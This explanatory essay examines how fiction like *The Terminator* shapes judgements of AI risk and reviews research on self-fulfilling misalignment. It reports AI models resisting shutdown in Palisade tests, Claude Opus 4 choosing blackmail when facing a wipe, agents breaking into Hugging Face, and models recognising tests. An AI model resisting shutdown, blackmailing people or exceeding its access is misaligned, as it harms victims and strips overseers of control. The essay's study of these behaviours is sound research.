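Yudkowsky complains that people treat fiction as evidence without noticing, though hardly anyone would defend doing so. Viewers cite *The Terminator* as if it were a historical case from another planet, even though they don't take it as a prophecy. He caught himself making the same mistake. In a discussion of brain implants, somebody mentioned a character in a Vernor Vinge novel whose implants hadn't made him very powerful. Yudkowsky objected that the man had lost most of his hardware, then remembered that the man was fictional.

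A storyteller also has to pick a single future and fill it with detail, while a forecaster can spread the probability over several and admit to not knowing. Each added detail makes a scenario more vivid, but it can't make it more likely:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \le P(A)$$

With some invented numbers:

| Scenario | Chance of the new detail, given the rest | Chance of the whole scenario |
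|---|---|---|
| An AI escapes human control and kills many people | | 10% |
| It is a military system | 30% | 3% |
| It attacks with nuclear weapons | 20% | 0.6% |
| It builds humanlike robots to hunt the survivors | 10% | 0.06% |
| The survivors defeat it | 10% | 0.006% |

By the last row, the scenario is recognisably *The Terminator*. It is much easier to picture than the first row, and about 1,700 times less likely. Even professionals mistake a more detailed scenario for a more likely one. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviets would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although its scenario required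 both events.

Detail can also make people too dismissive. Someone who finds the robots far-fetched may reject the first row along with the last. But ruling out the full story in the last row would lower the chance of the first only from 10% to 9.995%.

Bostrom described a related error in *Existential Risks* (2002), which he called good-story bias. If films and novels shape people's sense of which futures are realistic, people will overrate futures that make good stories and underrate dull ones. For example, films rarely show humanity suddenly going extinct without warning. Bostrom noted that this might be much more probable than heroes fighting off robot warriors, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch. Correcting for the bias would shift probability from robot wars to duller disasters, and he thought it might raise the estimate of total extinction risk. A sceptic who blames films for exaggerating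 AI risk therefore can't assume that correcting for their influence would lower the estimate of that risk.

Bostrom only supposed that films have this influence, and the evidence from audiences is mixed. Yudkowsky went further and suspected that a two-hour film could badly distort a viewer's judgement. In Young and Carpenter's experiment, reminding people of killer-robot films had no significant effect on the sample as a whole, which counts somewhat against Yudkowsky's suspicion.

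The best reply to Yudkowsky is that films, though not evidence, can show people a possibility they hadn't considered, which they can then investigate by other means. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. James Cameron would presumably have made *The Terminator* whether or not real AI would be dangerous, so the film shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the danger. *WarGames* seems to have alerted Reagan to a possibility in this way. He asked about computer break-ins after seeing it and got his evidence from General Vessey.

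Yudkowsky thinks people underestimate how much work it takes to decide which possibilities deserve attention. He measures this work in bits of evidence, each of which doubles the odds. Suppose the world of *The Matrix*, with its people kept in capsules, starts at odds of 1 to $2^{100}$. After 98 bits of evidence the odds are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, and ten more bits bring it to 99.6%. Nearly all the evidence is needed just to make the scenario worth discussing, and anyone who begins by asking "will it be like *The Matrix*?" has skipped that step. This is a good reason not to use films to choose which dangers to look at first, though a film can still add one to a list that people have drawn up in other ways.

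### What drama adds

Another argument accepts that AI may be dangerous and blames films for showing the wrong danger:

1. Screenwriters give AI certain features because a story needs them, whether or not a dangerous AI would have them.
2. People who learn about AI from films come to expect danger in that form.
3. So they will fear the wrong things and overlook dangers that come without those features.

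| Feature | Why the story needs it | Mistake it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Malice | The audience wants a villain | Trusting a system because it is friendly |
| Sudden awakening | The plot needs a turning point | Waiting for signs of consciousness before taking precautions |
| A humanlike body | Actors need a part, and heroes need something to fight | Thinking software is harmless until robots improve |
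| A fair fight that people win | The heroes need a chance, and audiences like to see them win | Counting on being able to recover |

All four mistakes lead to complacency, although people usually accuse these films of causing panic. The journalist Matthew Yglesias, in *The case for Terminator analogies* (2022), quotes a BBC article that reassured readers that AI systems were far from being able to control a body. He calls this a red herring, because Skynet does its worst damage by launching missiles, which doesn't require a body.

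In HIIG's *Terminator won't save us* (2018), an essay for the Berlin internet research institute, Isabella Hermann, a political scientist who studies science fiction, argues that AI in these stories has to be "almighty, magical or mystical". She says the stories are about human wishes and fears, so nobody should expect them to portray AI accurately. German researchers had become so tired of robot pictures in news about AI that they started the hashtag #notmyrobots to collect misleading ones.

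A film also needs its disaster to happen within about two hours, which favours a sudden attack over slow decline. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts for the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One named the belief that it would come from rogue AI rather than from slow, accumulating harms to society. Another said the biggest risk was that people would dismiss catastrophe as impossible. These are selected answers, so they don't show how common either view is.

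Some plots still make sense without the dramatic features, though. *Colossus* would hardly change, because its computer has no humanlike body, bears no grudge and wins. Without its android and human victory, *The Terminator* would still have a coherent plot in which a military puts a system in charge of its weapons, the operators panic and try to switch it off, and it starts a nuclear war to stop them. But little of *Westworld* would remain if its theme park's robots broke down in an ordinary way.

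*AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not*, by the pseudonymous writer skluug (2022), reduces the core of the rogue-AI story to the claims that people may create AI more powerful than themselves and that this AI may not share their goals. Neither claim requires the AI to be malicious or have a body. Skluug concedes that the films show a fair fight, since Skynet never does anything particularly clever, but thinks this makes the real danger "worse than Terminator".

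This defends the plot of *The Terminator*, but not necessarily what viewers remember of it. As Yglesias admits, the part that matters happens off screen, and people who saw the film once 20 years ago remember Arnold Schwarzenegger getting into fights.

Recent events support both sides of this argument. In tests by the research group Palisade in 2025, some OpenAI models interfered with a script that was about to shut them down, occasionally even after being told to allow it. The models may have been partly confused about which instruction took priority, but hatred isn't needed to explain what they did. Like those models, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 had no bodies, and METR found no sign of hatred. Someone watching for a malicious robot would have missed both cases. The cases also make it harder to dismiss these plots as pure drama, although neither came close to a takeover.

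### Distraction from present harms

Hermann's larger complaint is that science fiction draws attention away from what AI already does. Her example is predictive policing in the United States, where software trained on past records sends officers after the groups that police used to suspect most, mainly African Americans. In outline:

1. Attention, money and lawmakers' time are limited.
2. Stories about rogue AI, and warnings that sound like them, direct these towards a future takeover.
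3. So less is left for the harms AI causes now.

In *AI, science (fiction) and the need for a human-centric approach in academia*, Hermann (2024) notes that warnings of human extinction echo *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, and that some of the people giving them run the companies building AI. She writes that it is still debated whether the warnings are more than marketing and a distraction from privacy, copyright and working conditions. An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the vivid thought experiments in books by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark make superhuman AI very easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean it is the greatest risk.

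Hermann also thinks the all-powerful machines in these films often stand for institutions that nobody can hold to account. In the 2020 television version of *Brave New World*, for example, an AI replaces the human rulers of Aldous Huxley's novel. Her interpretation weakens her argument, because a viewer who takes Skynet as a metaphor for unaccountable power might pay more attention to police software.

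The argument also assumes that total attention is fixed. If takeover stories claim a share $s$ of all the attention AI gets, then present harms lose out only when the total grows by a factor of less than

$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

If the share of interest in AI that goes to present harms falls from 25% to 20%, those harms still get more attention than before as long as the stories and warnings raise total interest by more than 25%. Whether they raise it that much is an empirical question.

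Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this question in three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated the risks.

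The headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first experiment people also rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing those. The strongest support for the distraction argument came from the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference was just short of significance after correction for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been chance. People in that experiment thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

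When Hoes announced the result, she said it showed that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* objects to that phrase but notes that any bias she had was against the extinction warnings, so sympathy with them can't easily explain the finding.

The experiments are good evidence about how headlines affect individual readers, but they don't settle what years of films might do. They also don't settle how institutions choose among risks, because a person can rate every risk highly in a survey, while a legislature has to decide which bill to debate first. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the result leaves open how institutions set their agendas and spend their money.

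News coverage hasn't focused mainly on AI takeovers either. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted the AI risks reported by news media in 27 countries into six categories. Harms to society, especially economic and political ones, came first, and existential risks came fifth, ahead of only environmental risks.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examined critics' claim that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that the warnings caused the increase. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted both the money and the worry. Uuk has a stake in the answer because he works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extreme risks from AI. Still, the critics need evidence that the warnings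 drove investment, and they haven't supplied it.

The incidents of 2026 make it harder to separate future dangers from present ones. In the break-in at Hugging Face, an AI did something its makers hadn't intended and harmed a real victim. Better monitoring of agents would help now and might also help against something worse later. But it would do nothing for people whom predictive policing treats unfairly, so Hermann's concern about them still stands.

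### Where the fear came from

Some critics go further and say that the fear of AI takeover itself comes from fiction:

1. People fear an AI takeover because stories gave them the idea.
2. Stories aren't evidence.
3. So the fear is groundless and can be discounted.

Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, makes a scholarly version of this argument that covers experts as well as the public. She traces the fear that machines will take over to the mathematicians Alan Turing and Irving John Good, and from Turing to Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose characters destroy nearly three centuries' worth of machines in case they evolve and take over. Butler meant the comparison between machines and living things to be absurd, but Turing took it seriously and wrote in 1951 that we should eventually "expect the machines to take control", as in *Erewhon*. Good wrote in the 1960s that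 it is "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously".

The conclusion doesn't follow from this history, because a belief can have a silly origin and still be true. skluug quotes the philosopher Toby Ord on *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, which appeared around the time asteroid detection won political support. A senator who first heard about asteroids from *Armageddon* would still have been right that one could hit the Earth.

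In the passage Heffernan quotes, Turing also gave reasons, saying that thinking machines wouldn't die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. These reasons are speculative, and Heffernan is right that he had no data, but mentioning a novel alongside them makes them no better or worse. Likewise, anyone can check Omohundro's argument about shutdown without knowing what films he had seen.

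Knowing where a belief came from helps in deciding how much to trust the people who hold it. Suppose Priya puts the chance of an AI takeover at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. She then meets a worried expert, and she thinks an expert would be twice as likely to worry if the danger were real. Her odds rise to 2 to 9, or 18%. Three worried experts who had reached their views independently would raise her odds to 8 to 9, or 47%. If she then learns that all three absorbed the idea from the same film, she should return to 10%. She shouldn't go lower, because the discovery removes their support for the risk without giving her any evidence that AI is safe.

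Experts who argue publicly about AI risk do give reasons for their views. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the arguments from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk, and had people check a sample. Optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about what causes what and what will happen next. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Koçak and colleagues point out that the reasons people state may not be the ones that convinced them, so films could still have influenced the experts, but others can test the reasons they gave.

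Films can also make people doubt AI risk. Someone who dismisses the idea of an AI takeover because it sounds like *The Terminator* is relying on a film as much as someone who fears a takeover because of the film.

The discounting argument has become weaker since 2025 because people now have sources other than films. Somebody who worries about AI agents after reading METR's report has learned about them from records of what the agents did. Records of a break-in still don't show that AI will take over, and a reader who draws that conclusion by thinking of Skynet is relying on the film.

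### The dispute over the Terminator comparison

People who worry about AI disagree about whether to mention *The Terminator*. In a 2021 podcast that skluug quotes, the journalist Kelsey Piper said that films in which robots develop "a deep loathing for humanity" had damaged work on AI risk, because anyone who pictures that will think the whole subject ridiculous. In 2018 Yudkowsky said everyone on all sides was annoyed with journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article.

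skluug replies that Skynet attacks people because it sees them as a threat, so the complaint about hatred suits *The Matrix* better, where a machine calls humanity a plague. He also calls the reasoning behind the denials "fundamentally dishonest", although he doesn't think anyone is deceiving people on purpose, and he thinks the denials could easily backfire. A speaker who says the danger is nothing like *The Terminator*, and then describes machines wiping out humanity, will leave the audience wondering what they have misunderstood.

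Yglesias suggests that when somebody asks an AI safety researcher whether the work is about the Terminator, the researcher should answer "Basically!" and then explain which part of the film is relevant. A defence system that decides all of humanity is the threat is close to the real concern, though nobody is worried about androids with shotguns. This answer seems better than a flat yes or no because it tells the listener which parts of the comparison are accurate. Yglesias is less convincing when he argues that worried researchers should embrace the films because complacent ones dislike them, since both groups could dislike the films for being misleading.

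Whether it helps to compare AI risk to *The Terminator* may depend on the audience. *Followup on Terminator*, a reply to skluug, argues that "no, not like Terminator" is probably a much better message for some important audiences, namely engineers and policy staff, whose jobs favour practical people. That sounds plausible, but both this claim and the opposing ones are guesses. The closest thing to a test is Young and Carpenter's experiment, in which calling weapons "killer robots" made no significant difference to most people's opinions.

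*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. It argues that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public action, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, a campaigner who uses *The Terminator* may be understood immediately and still persuade nobody to act.

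Skluug and Yglesias wrote in early 2022, when there were few real cases to cite and a famous film was an obvious place to start. Someone explaining AI risk now can start with the agents that broke into Hugging Face, without then having to explain that the risk doesn't depend on androids.

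## What AI models learn from stories about hostile AI

Stories about hostile AI may affect AI systems as well as people. Companies train language models on large amounts of text, including novels, scripts, plot summaries and arguments about whether *The Terminator* is realistic. Some researchers suspect that models behave badly partly because so much of this text describes AI behaving badly. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave this hypothesis its usual name, self-fulfilling misalignment, in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025). He thinks the mechanism is probably real, but he calls the problem "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

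### How a story could become an action

Companies train language models in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of a text from the text before it. To predict the next line of a film script well, it has to learn how different kinds of characters usually behave. In post-training, the company uses sample conversations and rewards to make the model act as a helpful assistant rather than as any of the other characters it could imitate.

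A test may put the model in a situation that post-training didn't cover. If the situation resembles the start of a story about a rogue AI, the model may continue it the way such stories usually go. A model with email access can act out that continuation.

Suppose that AIs facing shutdown resort to blackmail in 80% of the rogue-AI stories a model has learned from, and in 2% of all other text about AIs facing shutdown. (These numbers are invented.) If $w$ is the weight the model gives to being in such a story, then

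$$P(\text{blackmail}) = 0.8w + 0.02(1-w)$$

The chance is 72% at $w = 0.9$ and 10% at $w = 0.1$. A company could lower this chance by adding stories in which AI behaves well to the training data, which would reduce the 80%, or by post-training the model to treat the situation as ordinary work, which would reduce $w$.

Models can pick up behaviour from descriptions alone. Transformer describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent makes Pangolin. When they told the model it was Latent's AI, it answered in German.

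### Four models trained on different text

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of the hypothesis in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on web text with most of the material about AI removed. The third and fourth were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% machine-written documents. The third model's documents described AIs choosing badly, and the fourth's described AIs choosing well.

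The models answered 4,174 questions, each of which described a situation and offered two actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. A model's misalignment score is how often it picks the bad option. The added documents covered situations from 2,671 of the questions, and the other 1,503 tested whether any effect carried over to situations the documents didn't cover.

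| Training text | Matching questions | New questions | Matching questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Aligned AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The last column shows results for models told to be helpful, honest and harmless. Post-training narrowed the gap between the ordinary model and the one trained with added text about aligned AI, from 36 points to 25.

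The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Tice and colleagues presented the options in both orders, so a model that guesses will score 50%. The model trained with added documents about misaligned AI did no worse than guessing, and after post-training it did better than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may correct bad behaviour more easily when a model has seen plenty of it. But when they added the same kind of documents only near the end of pretraining, the score worsened to between 67% and 74%, and it was still above 40% after post-training. Bad examples can clearly make a model choose worse, but the effect depends heavily on when the model sees them.

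A choice between two letters is also weak evidence of what a model would do with real tools. Tice and colleagues acknowledge this, and they trained each kind of model only once because of the cost. Two publicly available models of similar size, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, scored 8% and 13% on the same questions without the added documents, so other training can produce similar scores.

The experiment also can't show what films and novels contribute, because the filter removed fiction and non-fiction together, and the added documents included research papers and news articles as well as science fiction and plot summaries. Tice and colleagues then tried fiction by itself, adding 5,219 public-domain stories rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a steadfast AI companion. These stories helped much less than the documents about high-stakes choices, perhaps because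 most of a novel is about other things, or because the documents closely resembled the test.

### Claude and the blackmail test

In 2025 Anthropic published a test in which a model works as an email assistant at a fictional company. Its instructions give it a goal, such as serving American interests. It learns from the emails that the company is about to wipe it and that the employee in charge of the wipe is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's May 2026 post *Teaching Claude why*.

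In *Teaching Claude Why*, the technical version of that post, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations. Anthropic might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour in safety training, the behaviour might have spread from training for other skills, or the safety training might have had gaps, so that Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They concluded that the gaps were largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools to use.

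On their account, Claude treated the test as "the beginning of a dramatic story" and acted as an AI would be expected to act in one. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude. The safety training was about an assistant named Claude, so this fits the idea that the model was playing a part. But it also behaved badly quite often when the AI was called Claude.

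The researchers then tried several remedies on test versions of Claude:

- They trained a model on thousands of near-copies of the test in which the AI behaved well. This reduced bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%.
- When the AI in those examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%.
- They trained a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas of their own. This worked as well as the best near-copies with a twenty-eighth of the text.
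- They trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave) and stories about well-behaved AIs. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

One set of about 12,000 stories described an AI's thoughts as it set boundaries, coped with self-criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations. Adding these stories to the other documents reduced bad behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The effect is more impressive because the stories weren't about blackmail. The Next Web (2026) reported that Anthropic's fictional AIs faced the same kinds of situation as the one in the test, but that is true of the near-copies, not these stories.

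Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5's score means less than it seems because Anthropic trained it and Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies of the test, as Kutasov and colleagues disclose. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. The perfect scores of Opus 4.5 and later models are better evidence because Anthropic didn't train those models on the near-copies.

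### Whether science fiction is to blame

Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes Anthropic's view that the main cause of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Part of this view is that the behaviour came from pretraining and that safety training failed to remove it. Anthropic has reasonable evidence for that part, because changing only the documents changed the behaviour, and further safety training reduced it.

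The other claim is that the model learned its bad behaviour from science fiction. Kutasov and colleagues say only that this is "most likely", and they report no experiment that separates fiction from essays, forum posts or research papers. The success of the good stories doesn't show that fiction was the source, because they might have helped no matter what kind of text the model had learned the behaviour from. The best-documented case of a model copying an AI in its training text involves research. According to Transformer, Anthropic found that Claude 4 sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from transcripts that Anthropic had published in a study of deception.

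The model could also have learned from stories about people. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories with only human characters. In 100 of them, a helpful character was insulted and then gave subtly harmful advice. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. Models also copied helpful characters more readily than dismissive ones, apparently because the helpful ones were more like the assistant. If this holds for pretraining, HAL, who is courteous and useful until he starts killing the crew, would be a worse influence than the Terminator. A human blackmailer in a novel might also influence models.

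*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) suggests that self-preservation can arise without stories, as a side effect of pursuing a goal. One of the blackmailing models reasoned this way, writing that decommissioning would end its ability to serve American interests. But a model could have learned that reasoning from stories or from essays about AI risk, so what it wrote doesn't show which explanation is right. The paper also notes that researchers had deliberately removed the acceptable options in tests of this kind, and that Anthropic had not seen such blackmail in real use.

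Researchers could test the role of fiction by training one model without stories about AI, another without non-fiction about AI, and a third with the same amount of unrelated text removed. If fiction is the main cause of bad behavior, the first model should behave best.

The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that pretraining matters much less than post-training. Claude mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, not like a film robot. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, fake documents about Claude cheating on tasks made it cheat more, but ordinary post-training removed most of the effect. AI Futures also expected post-training to use a growing share of computing and so have more influence. A reader objected that a model might still fall back on characters from pretraining in situations very different from those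 in its post-training. Anthropic later gave much the same explanation for the blackmail.

### What outside researchers found

Outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's experiments exactly without Claude's original model and training data, but they have tested similar methods. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) compared three versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One version trained on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AI, another on the same number about misaligned AI, and the third on neither. All three then trained on mathematics, coding and reasoning, but not on safety.

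The versions still ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' questions, but the differences were smaller. They did not differ significantly on average in more realistic tests with tools. In the blackmail test, however, the version trained on documents about aligned AI did best, and the one trained on documents about misaligned AI also did better than the one trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have worked by drawing attention to the subject, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved. If so, copying the AIs it has read about doesn't fully explain a model's behavior. The result doesn't refute Anthropic, because the documents weren't Anthropic's and the model had no safety training for them to build on.

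In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues found that such training can be fragile. They trained a model on 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about a charter of fair trading rules, then trained it to choose ships for trading runs. In every example, the choice that followed the charter also made the most profit. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. But when 164 of the 8,192 examples instead favoured profit over the charter, the rate dropped to 13%. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as much as before.

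What a model says, or how it does on a single test, may not show how it will behave in other situations. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites an Anthropic study in which standard safety training made a model behave well in chat, but the model continued to misbehave in tasks that required it to take actions.

A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. Transformer reports that in some tests Claude Sonnet 4 identified the situation as a test less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 80% for Sonnet 4.5. Newer models could also have been trained on public discussion of the blackmail test. Anthropic accepts that its checks can't rule out catastrophic actions in other situations. In July 2026 it disclosed break-ins at three organisations, which began about six months after Haiku 4.5's release.

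### Writing and choosing better stories

If bad examples make models worse, good ones might make them better. AI Futures suggests giving an AI a million stories about AIs that cooperate with people. A company can have a language model write these stories, and it doesn't have to restart training to use them. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding documents about aligned AI in only the last 1% of pretraining worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. The models trained on these documents scored two to four points lower on general ability tests.

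Positive stories about AI may matter more as AI improves. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals*, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger worries that a model could behave well as an assistant but worse once it regards itself as superhuman, because text about superhuman AI is much more negative.

This doesn't mean screenwriters should make their robots nicer. One more film would be a tiny part of the training text, and a story that gets people to think about a danger may do more good than harm. Turner added a note asking people to change how companies train AI, not what people say about it. Someone replying to his post pointed out that it is also too late to avoid the subject, since *2001* is already in the training text.

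Companies could instead leave out hostile stories or label them as bad examples. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, leaving out text about AI helped less than adding good examples, possibly because the model trained without that text had seen hardly any AIs facing a difficult choice. A model that knows nothing about AI deception would also be less useful to researchers trying to prevent it. There is a stronger case for removing descriptions of how researchers monitor AI, because these could help a model avoid being caught even if it has never read a story about hostile AI.
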